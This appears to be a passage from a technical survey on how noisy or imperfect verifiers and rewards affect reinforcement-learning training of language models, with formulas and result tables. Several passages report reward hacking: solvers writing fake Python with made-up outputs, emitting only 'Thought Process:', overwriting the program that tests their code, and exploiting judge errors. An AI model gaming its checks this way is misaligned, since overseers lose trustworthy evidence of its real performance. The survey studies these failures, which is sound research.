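Some oracles are reliable, but checking a whole answer with them takes many calls. An eight-sentence biography may contain about 30 separate claims, and each takes a call to a fact-checking system that uses Wikipedia. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to pick the claim most likely to be false, and sent only that claim to the oracle. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the claim is false, the solver gets 1 if it is true, and the other gets 0.

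A perfect critic would need to check only the most doubtful claim in a text, because if that claim were true, the text would contain no errors. For the largest-sum program that starts at zero, such a critic would propose [−3, −1], where the program fails, rather than [5], where it gives the right answer.

The table gives results for biographies by Qwen3-8B, with the number of claims averaged over the test biographies.

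| Training method | True claims | False claims | Share true | Oracle calls in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | None |
| Check every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Check the critic's choice | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The critic cut oracle calls by a factor of 5.7 with slightly better accuracy. It has to keep learning alongside the solver. In tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, a frozen critic gave a similar share of true claims (82.5%, compared with 81.7% for one trained alongside the solver), but largely because the solver wrote less, and the number of true claims fell from 21.6 to 17.8. The oracle's verdicts also have to be reliable. Replacing them with random ones lowered the share of true claims to 60.7%, below the untrained model's 61.9%.

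For code, RLAC ran 192,000 tests during training, compared with 7.86 million for a method that ran every test. Much of that reduction came from training on about 2,000 problems instead of 22,000. RLAC scored 53.2 on average across several benchmarks, compared with 52.3 for the other method.

### Combining weak judges

If no single judge is reliable, several weak ones may be more accurate together, provided that the better judges count for more. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built Weaver, a system that combines 33 language-model judges and reward models and estimates how accurate each one is. Weaver needs labels for only 1% of the data, for example 5 to 10 questions, and uses them mainly to estimate what share of the answers is correct. It then estimates each judge's accuracy from how often the judges agree.

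In a simple case, half the answers are correct, and each judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. If two judges with accuracies a and b make independent errors, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

This can be rearranged as:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

Suppose judges A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two values that involve A and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.16 ÷ 0.12 = 0.64, where a is the probability that A is right. If the judges are better than chance, A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 60% for C.

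Now suppose A accepts an answer while B and C reject it. A's verdict favors the answer by 9 to 1. B's counts against it by 4 to 1 and C's by 1.5 to 1, which multiply to 6 to 1. The odds that the answer is correct are therefore 9 to 6, a probability of 60%, although a majority vote would reject it.

As with votes among programs, the main weakness is the assumption that errors are independent. If B and C share some mistakes and agree 62% of the time instead of 56%, the calculation estimates A's accuracy at 78% and B's at 92%, so B gets the most weight even though A is more accurate.

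Weaver nevertheless worked well for choosing among answers. *Beyond Strict Verification* (Saad-Falcon and Juravsky) reports tests on four mathematics, science and general-knowledge benchmarks, with 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B. The first answer was right 68.4% of the time, and the most common answer 72.2%. Choosing with an unweighted average of ten reward models reached 69.1%, while Weaver reached 86.2%. A perfect judge would have reached 91.9%. An updated version of the Weaver paper gives Weaver's average as 87.7%.

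Using the scores for training was less successful. Saad-Falcon and Juravsky trained a small model to imitate Weaver's scores, then used it to rank a 1-billion-parameter solver's answers to mathematics problems. They paired high-ranked answers with low-ranked ones and trained the solver to prefer the high-ranked ones. In two training runs, the solver never did better than it had before training. The small model ranked a right answer above a wrong one in only 14% to 16% of the pairs, and a wrong answer above a right one in 7% to 8%. In the rest, both answers were right or both were wrong. Choosing one answer from 100 only requires a right answer to be ranked first, but this training also depends on how the other answers are ranked.

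## How much error in the reward can training tolerate?

Most substitutes for a reference program sometimes give wrong verdicts. To measure the damage, researchers usually add errors to a reliable oracle's verdicts during training, then test the solver with the error-free verdicts. Some have concluded that an imperfect oracle is good enough, and others that errors in the training data are destructive. The damage depends on how often the oracle is wrong and on whether its mistakes follow a pattern that the solver can learn.

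### What J predicts

Suppose an oracle accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and its errors depend only on whether an answer is right. If accepted answers earn a reward of 1 and rejected ones earn 0, a right answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one earns 0.3. The difference, 0.6, is the oracle's J.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which leaves this difference unchanged, and then divides by the standard deviation. If half of the solver's answers are right, the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.49. In a large group, the average advantage is therefore 0.6 ÷ 0.49 = 1.22 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. With a perfect oracle, the gap is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The imperfect reward still moves the solver in the right direction, but its signal is about 61% as strong.

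Errors in the reward weaken the training signal more on hard tasks. If only 10% of the answers are right, the gap is 1.25 with this oracle and 3.33 with a perfect one, so the signal is 38% as strong.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means over a whole training run. They treated each task as a choice among a few typical solutions and tracked the total probability of the wrong ones. Their equations predict three outcomes:

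- If J is above zero, the probability of a wrong answer falls toward zero.
- If J is zero, it changes only by chance.
- If J is below zero, it rises toward one.

Any positive J should therefore lead to the same final accuracy, and a lower J should only make training slower. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the compute needed. The prediction assumes that the solver sometimes gets the task right, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. It also assumes that training has no KL penalty, a common term that discourages the solver from moving far from its original behavior. With a KL penalty, the final accuracy depends on J.

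To test the predictions, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and changed some of the test verdicts at random. The table shows the share of held-out problems the model solved on its first try, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model solved 12.8%.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
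| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes at zero, as predicted. Training stopped after two passes through the data, so the experiment does not show whether the noisy runs eventually catch up.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* gives a reason for doubt. In its experiments with models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, letting the solver make many more attempts per problem did not recover the accuracy lost to random errors. Extra attempts differ from extra training steps, since they make each advantage more precise but do not raise J. Still, both experiments suggest that errors reduce accuracy when the budget is fixed.

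Random rewards have a J of zero, yet they sometimes appear to work. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse, and most of the Qwen gain disappeared on problems from a 2025 contest. One explanation is that Qwen had already seen the benchmark, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems from the first 60% of their text. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a gain on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a reward is reliable.

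### Whether false positives or false negatives cost more

In the Python experiment, accepting 70% of wrong programs did more damage than rejecting 70% of right ones, although J was 0.3 in both cases. In the GSM8K experiments, however, false negatives lowered accuracy faster than false positives did.

The formula for the advantage gap, J divided by the standard deviation, may explain part of this disagreement. The table shows the gap in a large group for two oracles with a J of 0.3.

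| Share of the solver's answers that are right | Oracle accepts 70% of wrong answers | Oracle rejects 70% of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.68 | 1.76 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 1.76 | 0.68 |

False positives do more damage than false negatives when the solver is usually wrong, because they vastly outnumber the few real successes. The reverse holds when the solver is usually right, because false negatives then outnumber the few real failures.

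The Python solver never got more than about 21% of the held-out problems right, so the formula correctly predicts that false positives would harm it more. The predicted difference is smaller for groups of eight, the size used in that experiment. At a success rate of 10%, the gaps are 0.60 and 0.76. The GSM8K solvers may have been right much more often, which would reverse the order.

This comparison applies only to random errors. If the solver can learn what triggers an error, false positives are much more dangerous.

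### Errors that the solver can learn to trigger

A random error reverses the verdict by chance, while a systematic error depends on some property of the task or the answer. For example, a test suite without an all-negative list accepts the zero mistake every time. The rate of systematic errors can change during training, because the solver may learn to produce or avoid whatever causes them.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a true oracle is easy to build. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, introducing one kind of error into the reward at a time.

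| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Mostly a delay |
| Right answers rejected if they use a certain formatting symbol | Delay |
| Right answers rejected if they are in English | Longer delay |
| Wrong answers accepted if they are close to the right one | Plateau |
| Wrong answers accepted if they contain "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Wrong answers accepted if they contain "python" | Collapse |

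Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% without errors, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. With "Certainly", the solver began its answers with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic. Once nearly every answer contained the word, all the attempts in a group earned the same reward, so learning stopped. With "python", the solver wrote what looked like a Python program and then made up the program's output. The optimiser reinforced this habit until the solver almost never got a sum right.

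The researchers explain the difference with a measure called conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect oracle would give to the answers containing the trigger. Suppose one of four answers is right, so a perfect oracle gives it an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If two wrong answers contain "python", its conditional advantage is −0.58. If the right answer and one wrong answer contain "Certainly", its conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58) ÷ 2, or about +0.58.

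A trigger that is common at the start tends to cause collapse if its conditional advantage is negative, because rewarding it reinforces bad answers, and a plateau if the advantage is positive. A rare trigger with a negative conditional advantage usually disappears, because the true part of the reward discourages it. If the advantage is positive, a rare trigger can spread along with the right answers and eventually cause a plateau.

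The error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to the outcome. Training could collapse even when the oracle accepted very few wrong answers at the start. Another test compared two oracles, one that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one and another that accepted only those on one side of it. The second oracle accepted fewer wrong answers but led to worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because it pushed the solver to guess consistently too high or too low.

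False negatives were much less harmful, even when they were very common. An oracle that rejected every answer in English initially rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, but only because they could avoid the error. If an oracle rejects every answer to a certain type of task, the solver cannot learn that type.

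Egashira and colleagues also tested occasional access to a true oracle. When they used it once every 10 steps, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing collapse required a true oracle every second step. In most cases the solver kept producing the trigger, so the faulty oracle eventually rewarded every attempt equally, and the solver learned only from the steps with the true oracle. This suggests that when reference programs are scarce, even a small share of reliable rewards can help considerably, but may not be enough if the other rewards encourage a bad habit.

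Natural errors can have the same effect. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to accept any answer that opened with a phrase typical of careful reasoning. After training, 94% of the solver's outputs were just "Thought Process:". In another experiment, the solver could overwrite the program that tested its code. It did so in 99.9% of attempts, and its true success rate was 1.2%.

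### Why some studies find that errors do little harm

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. They sometimes reversed every test result for a whole group of attempts. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the final score by less than 1 point, reversing 30% lowered it by about 2, and reversing 40% lowered it substantially. There were only 90 evaluation problems, so the true losses at 30% and below could be larger. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

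Reversing a whole group's rewards turns every advantage into its negative. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is:

(1 − p) × A − p × A = (1 − 2p) × A

where A is the advantage without errors. At 20%, the solver still gets 60% of the correct signal on average, and the researchers chose the reversed groups anew each time, so no task was consistently wrong.

Smaller errors did more damage. The table shows the best average test score after the researchers reversed 10% of the results in different ways.

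| What the researchers reversed | Best score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 |
| All results for a group of programs | 0.891 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.893 |
| All results for one program | 0.864 |
| Single test results | 0.854 |

Groups in which every program fails may account for part of the difference. If four programs all earn 0, reversing the whole group's results gives them all 1, and every advantage stays zero. Reversing only one program's results gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, so a wrong program gets an advantage of +1.73. Most of these settings had only one or two training runs per model, so the exact differences are uncertain.

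Tolerance also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B, trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of mathematics questions, reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when trained without reward errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked a dataset from earlier work, which had reported that a model could learn almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from right ones. They found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. They removed those problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct answers, and no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. The average loss across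 several benchmarks grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

The model had made these mistakes itself, so it could easily repeat them. Suppose it gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. If the answer key contains that wrong answer, the oracle accepts no right answers and half of the wrong ones. J for that question is −0.5, and training makes the mistake more likely. If half of the questions are like this and the other half have a perfect answer key, the average J is +0.25, but the model still gets worse on half of the questions. In the experiments by Plesner and colleagues, by contrast, every question had a positive J on average.

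A second experiment by Zhu and Kang is closer to the problem of faulty reference programs. The task was to turn a question into a database query, and the reward depended on whether the solver's query returned the same result as a human-written reference query. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples and found and corrected errors in 372 of them (62%). Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original references than on the corrected ones. The models could therefore tolerate many bad references, but correcting them was clearly worthwhile.

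### Leaky test suites

Unlike wrong answer keys, which can reject right answers, leaky test suites accept wrong programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) directly tested how much this matters. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 MBPP problems. One copy's reward came from the original tests, about three per problem, and the other's came from a stricter set of about 105 per problem. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds and 400 training steps.

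The leaky tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the model trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher on new problems, and the upper bound of the confidence interval was 0.75 points. The share of false positives among rewarded programs stayed nearly constant during training. In two other small models, it did not increase even after 800 steps.

Zhang examined all 2,821 of these false positives and confirmed mistakes in about 48%. In many of the others, the problem was in the stricter tests, which sometimes reject acceptable programs.

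The solver seems to have kept making mistakes it already made before training, rather than learning to exploit gaps in the tests. Untrained models produced the same wrong outputs on most of the problems with persistent false positives. The solver also had no single exploit to learn, because each gap accepts a different mistake. For example, starting the best sum at zero passes an incomplete test suite for the largest-sum task but does not help on other problems. Writing "python", by contrast, earned a reward on every arithmetic problem.

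A leaky test suite with correct expected outputs still accepts every correct program, so J for a task cannot fall below zero. But the solver can still learn the wrong thing, because in about 12% of the groups with an accepted program, all the accepted programs were false positives and the optimiser reinforced only wrong programs.

These results cover models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short programs. More capable models may exploit gaps more effectively, as the newer Claude model did in the audit of SWE-bench Verified.

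Before training starts, trainers can identify the problems whose tests accept the most incorrect programs. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed stricter ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives during training. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false positives. But this method requires stricter tests, which are hard to get when reference programs are scarce.

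### Cheap judges as rewards

A model that judges answers is likely to make systematic errors. Instead of running the MBPP tests, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye had a language model read each program and predict which tests it would pass. The solver's best score was 0.900 when the tests were run, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, rewards kept rising while the solver's true score fell to 0.652, which suggests that the solver was learning to exploit the judge's errors. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but the smaller one accepted more incorrect ones. The researchers trained only one solver with each judge.

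Judges can be more useful for tasks with no exact answer. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained solvers on medical, legal and financial questions, with a judge checking each response against a list of criteria. They compared 12 judges by having three more expensive models score the resulting solvers. Solvers trained with Gemma 4 26B, a model with freely available weights, scored on average only 1 point below those trained with the best judge in each setting. On a sample of medical questions, Gemma cost $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three evaluators.

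A judge's agreement with the expensive models did not reliably predict how well training would go. On difficult medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both agreed with those models at an F1 score of about 0.76. The solver trained with Gemma as the judge did well, but the one trained with Qwen3 8B ended up worse than before training. Qwen3 8B was also the solver in that run, which may have made the judge's mistakes easier to exploit. Training with a weak judge, LFM2 24B, also left the smallest solver well below its starting score.

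The evidence for cheap judges has two main limits. The expensive models may share some of the cheap judges' mistakes, so the evaluation could miss those mistakes. The researchers also chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing the training results, so someone starting a new project would not know in advance which cheap judge to use.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, a simple formula can remove their effect on the average reward:

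corrected reward = (reward − share of wrong answers accepted) ÷ J

For the oracle that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, an accepted answer gets (1 − 0.3) ÷ 0.6 = 1.17 and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.3) ÷ 0.6 = −0.5. Right answers then earn 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 on average, and wrong ones earn 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.

This correction does not help if J is close to zero. An oracle that accepts 55% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones has a J of 0.1, so the corrected reward is 5.5 for an accepted answer and −4.5 for a rejected one. The rewards still average 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, but individual rewards vary so much that the solver needs many more attempts to learn.

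GRPO also cancels the correction if it comes before the advantage calculation, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation undoes any fixed shift or positive scaling. The correction therefore has to come afterwards, and if the error rates are the same for every task, it then acts mainly like a change in the training step size.

Gupta and Joshi describe another method, forward correction, that needs only the false negative rate. A trainer can estimate this rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small verifier. When an oracle rejected correct answers in certain formats, forward correction raised the solver's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real oracles, it added only 1.2 to 2.8 points over uncorrected rule-based rewards.

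Zhu and Kang gave forward correction the true error rates for a dataset in which half of the answers were wrong. It did no better than ordinary GRPO, and neither did four other GRPO variants, including DAPO. The error rates give the share of wrong answers but do not identify them. On a question with a wrong answer key, the advantages point in the wrong direction, and multiplying them by a positive number does not change that. Forward correction also gave no consistent gains on the database queries. The only remedy that worked was checking the references and fixing them.

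For false negatives, a second check can be more useful than a formula. Gupta and Joshi cite TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that examines only answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. It raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made training steps 6% slower. But its false positive rate is unreported, so it could replace some harmless false negatives with more dangerous false positives.

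### Applying the results to trained verifiers

The experiments above all train solvers. A verifier learns from reward errors differently, because its output is a verdict on someone else's answer.

Suppose an oracle labels programs for training a verifier, and it accepts 40% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones. J is 0.3, so a solver could learn from this oracle. But the verifier is rewarded 40% of the time for accepting a correct program and 60% of the time for rejecting it. It is also rewarded 90% of the time for rejecting a wrong program, so it learns to reject everything. Training the verifier requires a stricter condition than a positive J. When the oracle's errors are random, the verifier can learn correct verdicts on single programs only if the oracle accepts more than half of correct programs and fewer than half of wrong ones.

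Comparing programs avoids this problem. Suppose the verifier is given one right program and one wrong one, and the trainer keeps only pairs in which the oracle accepted exactly one. The oracle accepts only the right program with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and only the wrong one with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The label is therefore correct in 86% of the kept pairs, so choosing the right program earns more reward on average. A positive J is enough for this to hold, which is an argument for training on lists of programs, as in *Aletheia*, when the labels are unreliable.

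Systematic errors may matter more for verifiers than for solvers. In Zhang's experiment, leaky tests did little damage, perhaps because each gap applied to only one problem. But a verifier has to learn what accepted programs have in common. If many test suites leave out unusual inputs, it could learn to ignore mistakes on such inputs across problems. None of these experiments tests whether this happens.

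On the other hand, a verifier that learns from stored labels has fewer ways to exploit its reward. The label is fixed before the verifier writes anything, so adding a word like "python" to its output cannot change the label. This protection disappears if another model grades the verifier's reasoning, as the meta-verifier does in DeepSeekMath-V2.

The solver experiments apply directly once a trained verifier supplies rewards to a solver. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a solver worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But high accuracy on a fixed set of answers is not enough, because the solver may find new answers that the verifier wrongly accepts. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both of the verifier's error rates on the solver's own answers at the start and end of training, and searching for answers that fool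 the verifier.

Such searches can also help improve a verifier. In one experiment, researchers found short pieces of text that made a judge accept wrong answers, then trained the judge to reject them. This prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. A new search still found text that made the improved judges accept 9% to 31% of wrong answers.

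## Can a model's agreement with itself replace an outside check?

When no reference program or trusted judge is available, the training system can have the solver attempt each question many times and treat the most common answer as correct. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, called this test-time reinforcement learning because the solver trains on the same questions it has to answer. For each question, they sampled 64 attempts and took the most common answer as the label. They then ran GRPO on 32 of the attempts, with a reward of 1 if the answer matched the label and 0 if it did not.

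Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, where the result was close to that of training on the true answers. On another competition set, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average attempt after training scored more than 20 points higher than its majority vote had before training.

Some of this gain may be recall, since MATH-500 was probably in Qwen2.5-Math's earlier training data. Llama 3.1 8B gained less, from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500 and from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME.

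### Right rewards from a wrong label

Suppose the question asks for the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in [4, −1, 2]. The answer is 5, but a solver that skips the −1 gets 6. If eight attempts give 6, 6, 5, 4, 3, 7, 2 and 1, the most common answer, 6, becomes the label, which is wrong. Five of the eight rewards are still right, because 4, 3, 7, 2 and 1 all earn 0, as they would if graded against the correct answer. The two 6s are wrongly rewarded, and the 5 wrongly earns 0.

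Zuo and colleagues call it a "lucky hit" when an answer gets the right reward even though the label is wrong. This happens when a wrong answer doesn't match the wrong label, so it is still marked wrong. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B started training on AIME 2024, 37% of the labels were correct but 92% of the rewards were, so about 87% of the rewards were right even on questions with a wrong label (0.37 + 0.63 × 0.87 ≈ 0.92). Each label was the model's most common answer, which made up only 16.6% of its answers, so few attempts matched a wrong label.

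The 92% overstates the quality of the training signal. In the example, GRPO gives each answer of 6 an advantage of +1.73 and every other answer, including the correct 5, an advantage of −0.58. J is negative for this question because the oracle accepts two of the seven wrong answers and rejects the only right one. The useful signal must come from questions where the majority is right. If training on those questions improves the solver's other answers, later votes produce better labels.

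This would explain why the method works best on questions the solver can already nearly answer. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into five difficulty levels and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each separately. The model gained 45.4 points on the easiest level and 16.8 on the hardest.

### When wrong answers converge

Rewarding the 6s makes them more common, which changes the next vote. The table continues the example.

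| Stage | Eight answers | Correct rewards | Advantage of a 6 | Advantage of a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 6, 6, 5, 4, 3, 7, 2, 1 | 5 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Converging | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 | 2 of 8 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Converged | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0 of 8 | 0 | None left |

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the solver's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is correct. Once the solver always gives that answer, it earns full reward on every attempt and learns nothing more.

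Weighting votes by similarity and confidence works only slightly better than ordinary voting. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) links attempts that give the same answer, with stronger links where the reasoning is similar and the model is confident, and then looks for the most tightly linked group. A correct minority can win this way. But if 8 attempts are right and 24 share a wrong answer, similarity alone is enough only if the right attempts resemble each other about 3.3 times as strongly as the wrong ones do. Confidence lowers that threshold if the model is more confident when it is right. Across 42 pairs of models and benchmarks, the method gained 21.7 points on average, while ordinary voting gained 20.4.

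He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared rewards based on voting with rewards based on the model's own confidence, and found that both amplify whatever the model already prefers. With every method, accuracy rose and then fell as training continued. When it fell depended mainly on how well the model's initial preferences matched the right answers, and much less on engineering choices.

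Gupta and Joshi report that even the most stable settings in that work collapsed by about 1,000 steps. In one run with majority voting, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. They also cite a separate experiment in which the solver's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as its training reward rose. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a solver trained on majority votes reasoned correctly through a problem and then gave "0" as its final answer, because "0" had become the answer its attempts agreed on.

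Average accuracy can hide the early damage. Gupta and Joshi describe runs on three models in which average accuracy held steady or rose, even though the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7% more.

Small question sets are safer to train on. He et al. found that they avoided collapse even when every initial majority answer was wrong, which helps to explain the good results on AIME. But nobody has a general way to tell beforehand which majority votes to trust. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* still listed the lack of a formal framework for this as an obstacle.

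### Programs that agree on generated inputs

Two correct programs can look different, so a vote on code has to compare what the programs do. In September 2026, *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* introduced a method for this, ERPO. The model writes ten inputs for each problem, without expected outputs, and the system adds the example inputs from the problem statement. It then runs 16 of the solver's programs on all these inputs. A program's score is the share of inputs on which it prints the most common output.

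As with separately written programs, agreement can mislead when programs share a mistake. On LiveCodeBench, 44.2% of the Qwen3-4B programs that agreed with the majority on every input were wrong, as were 51.9% of those by Qwen3-8B. Among programs that agreed on at most half of the inputs, more than 91% were wrong. Since about three-quarters of the untrained models' programs are wrong, full agreement is some evidence that a program is correct, but it is far too weak to certify it.

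ERPO therefore never rewards agreement. It ranks the 16 programs by score, ignores the top half and makes the low-scoring programs in the bottom half less likely. Penalties alone tend to make a model's output increasingly random, so ERPO also penalizes randomness above a fixed limit.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | LiveCodeBench, one try | LiveCodeBench, 16 tries | Three other benchmarks, one try |
|---|---|---|---|
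| None | 26.0% | 34.4% | 13.8% |
| GRPO on agreement scores | 27.8% | 30.9% | 13.3% |
| GRPO on the problems' public tests | 33.8% | 35.4% | 14.3% |
| ERPO | 36.7% | 46.3% | 25.4% |

ERPO did better than GRPO with the public tests, which are trustworthy but incomplete. But it cannot help when the correct programs are in the minority. Suppose ten of the 16 largest-sum programs wrongly start the best sum at zero and the other six are correct. On an input such as [−3, −1], the six correct programs get the lowest scores, so ERPO makes them less probable.

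### Self-judged solutions to Knights and Knaves puzzles

A model can also judge its own solutions one at a time. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, measured how close this comes to training with true labels. It used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. For example, A says "B is a knave" and B says "we are both knights". A can't be a knave, because B would then be a knight making a false statement. So A is a knight and B is a knave. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and the number of possible assignments doubles with each extra person, from 4 with two people to 256 with eight.

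The researchers had a single model, Gemma 3 4B, write several solutions to each puzzle as the solver and judge each solution several times as the verifier. They labeled a solution right if a large enough share of its verdicts (60%, for example) were positive and wrong if the same share were negative, and they dropped the rest. They then paired solutions labeled right with solutions labeled wrong and trained the model using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred solution in each pair more probable relative to the other. For comparison, an oracle labeled the solutions using the true answers.

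They tried several ways to strengthen the self-made labels. In the revision method, the solver rewrites a solution that the verifier rejected, and if the verifier accepts the new version, the two form a pair. Other variants repeated the process for three rounds, or moved from puzzles with two or three people to ones with four or five. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Training of Gemma 3 4B | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
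|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| Self-judged, one round | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Self-judged with revision | 75.8 | 46.4 | 17.1 | 42.2 |
| Self-judged, three rounds | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| Self-judged, easier then harder puzzles | 76.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 | 44.8 |
| Oracle labels, one round | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
| Oracle labels, easier then harder puzzles | 84.2 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 53.3 |

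Qi and colleagues report that self-judging trails training on oracle labels by roughly 8 to 13 points, but the upper figure compares one stage of self-judging with two stages of oracle training. When both methods get the same number of stages, the gap is 5.9 points after one stage and 8.5 after two. The self-judging results also use the best of several acceptance thresholds, which slightly inflates them. With a threshold of 80% in the second stage, the two-stage result was only 40.1%.

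If oracle labels are available for only some puzzles, it matters whether they come before or after the self-judged ones. Training on self-judged labels for the easier puzzles and then oracle labels for the harder ones reached 53.3%, the same as using oracle labels throughout. The reverse order reached at most 48.0%.

Larger models judged themselves better. Gemma 3 12B solved 47.5% of the puzzles before training, 52.8% after self-judging with revision and 53.6% after one round of training with oracle labels. Self-judging thus achieved 87% of the improvement from oracle labels, and the two versions were level on puzzles with six to eight people (27.5% with self-judging and 27.0% with oracle labels). The 1-billion-parameter model gained nothing from revision, partly because it often revised solutions that were already right. Qi and colleagues did not report results for the 12-billion-parameter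 model after two stages of oracle training, the comparison in which the smaller model fell furthest behind.

One round of self-judging also made the 4-billion-parameter model a more accurate verifier on the training puzzles. But its chance of finding at least one right solution in 32 tries hardly changed. The model had become more likely to produce solutions it could already find, as He and colleagues would predict. The gains were much smaller on open-ended mathematics and science prompts. On MATH-500, for example, the score rose from 75.8% to 77.4%.

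### Why some models learn from weak signals

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. They compared three kinds of weak signal: very few problems, wrong labels, and rewards the model generates itself.

When trained on only eight mathematics problems, the Qwen models improved for much longer than Llama before their training reward leveled off. The table shows gains in percentage points at the time the reward leveled off.

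| Model | Steps until the reward leveled off | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on hard science problems |
|---|---|---|---|
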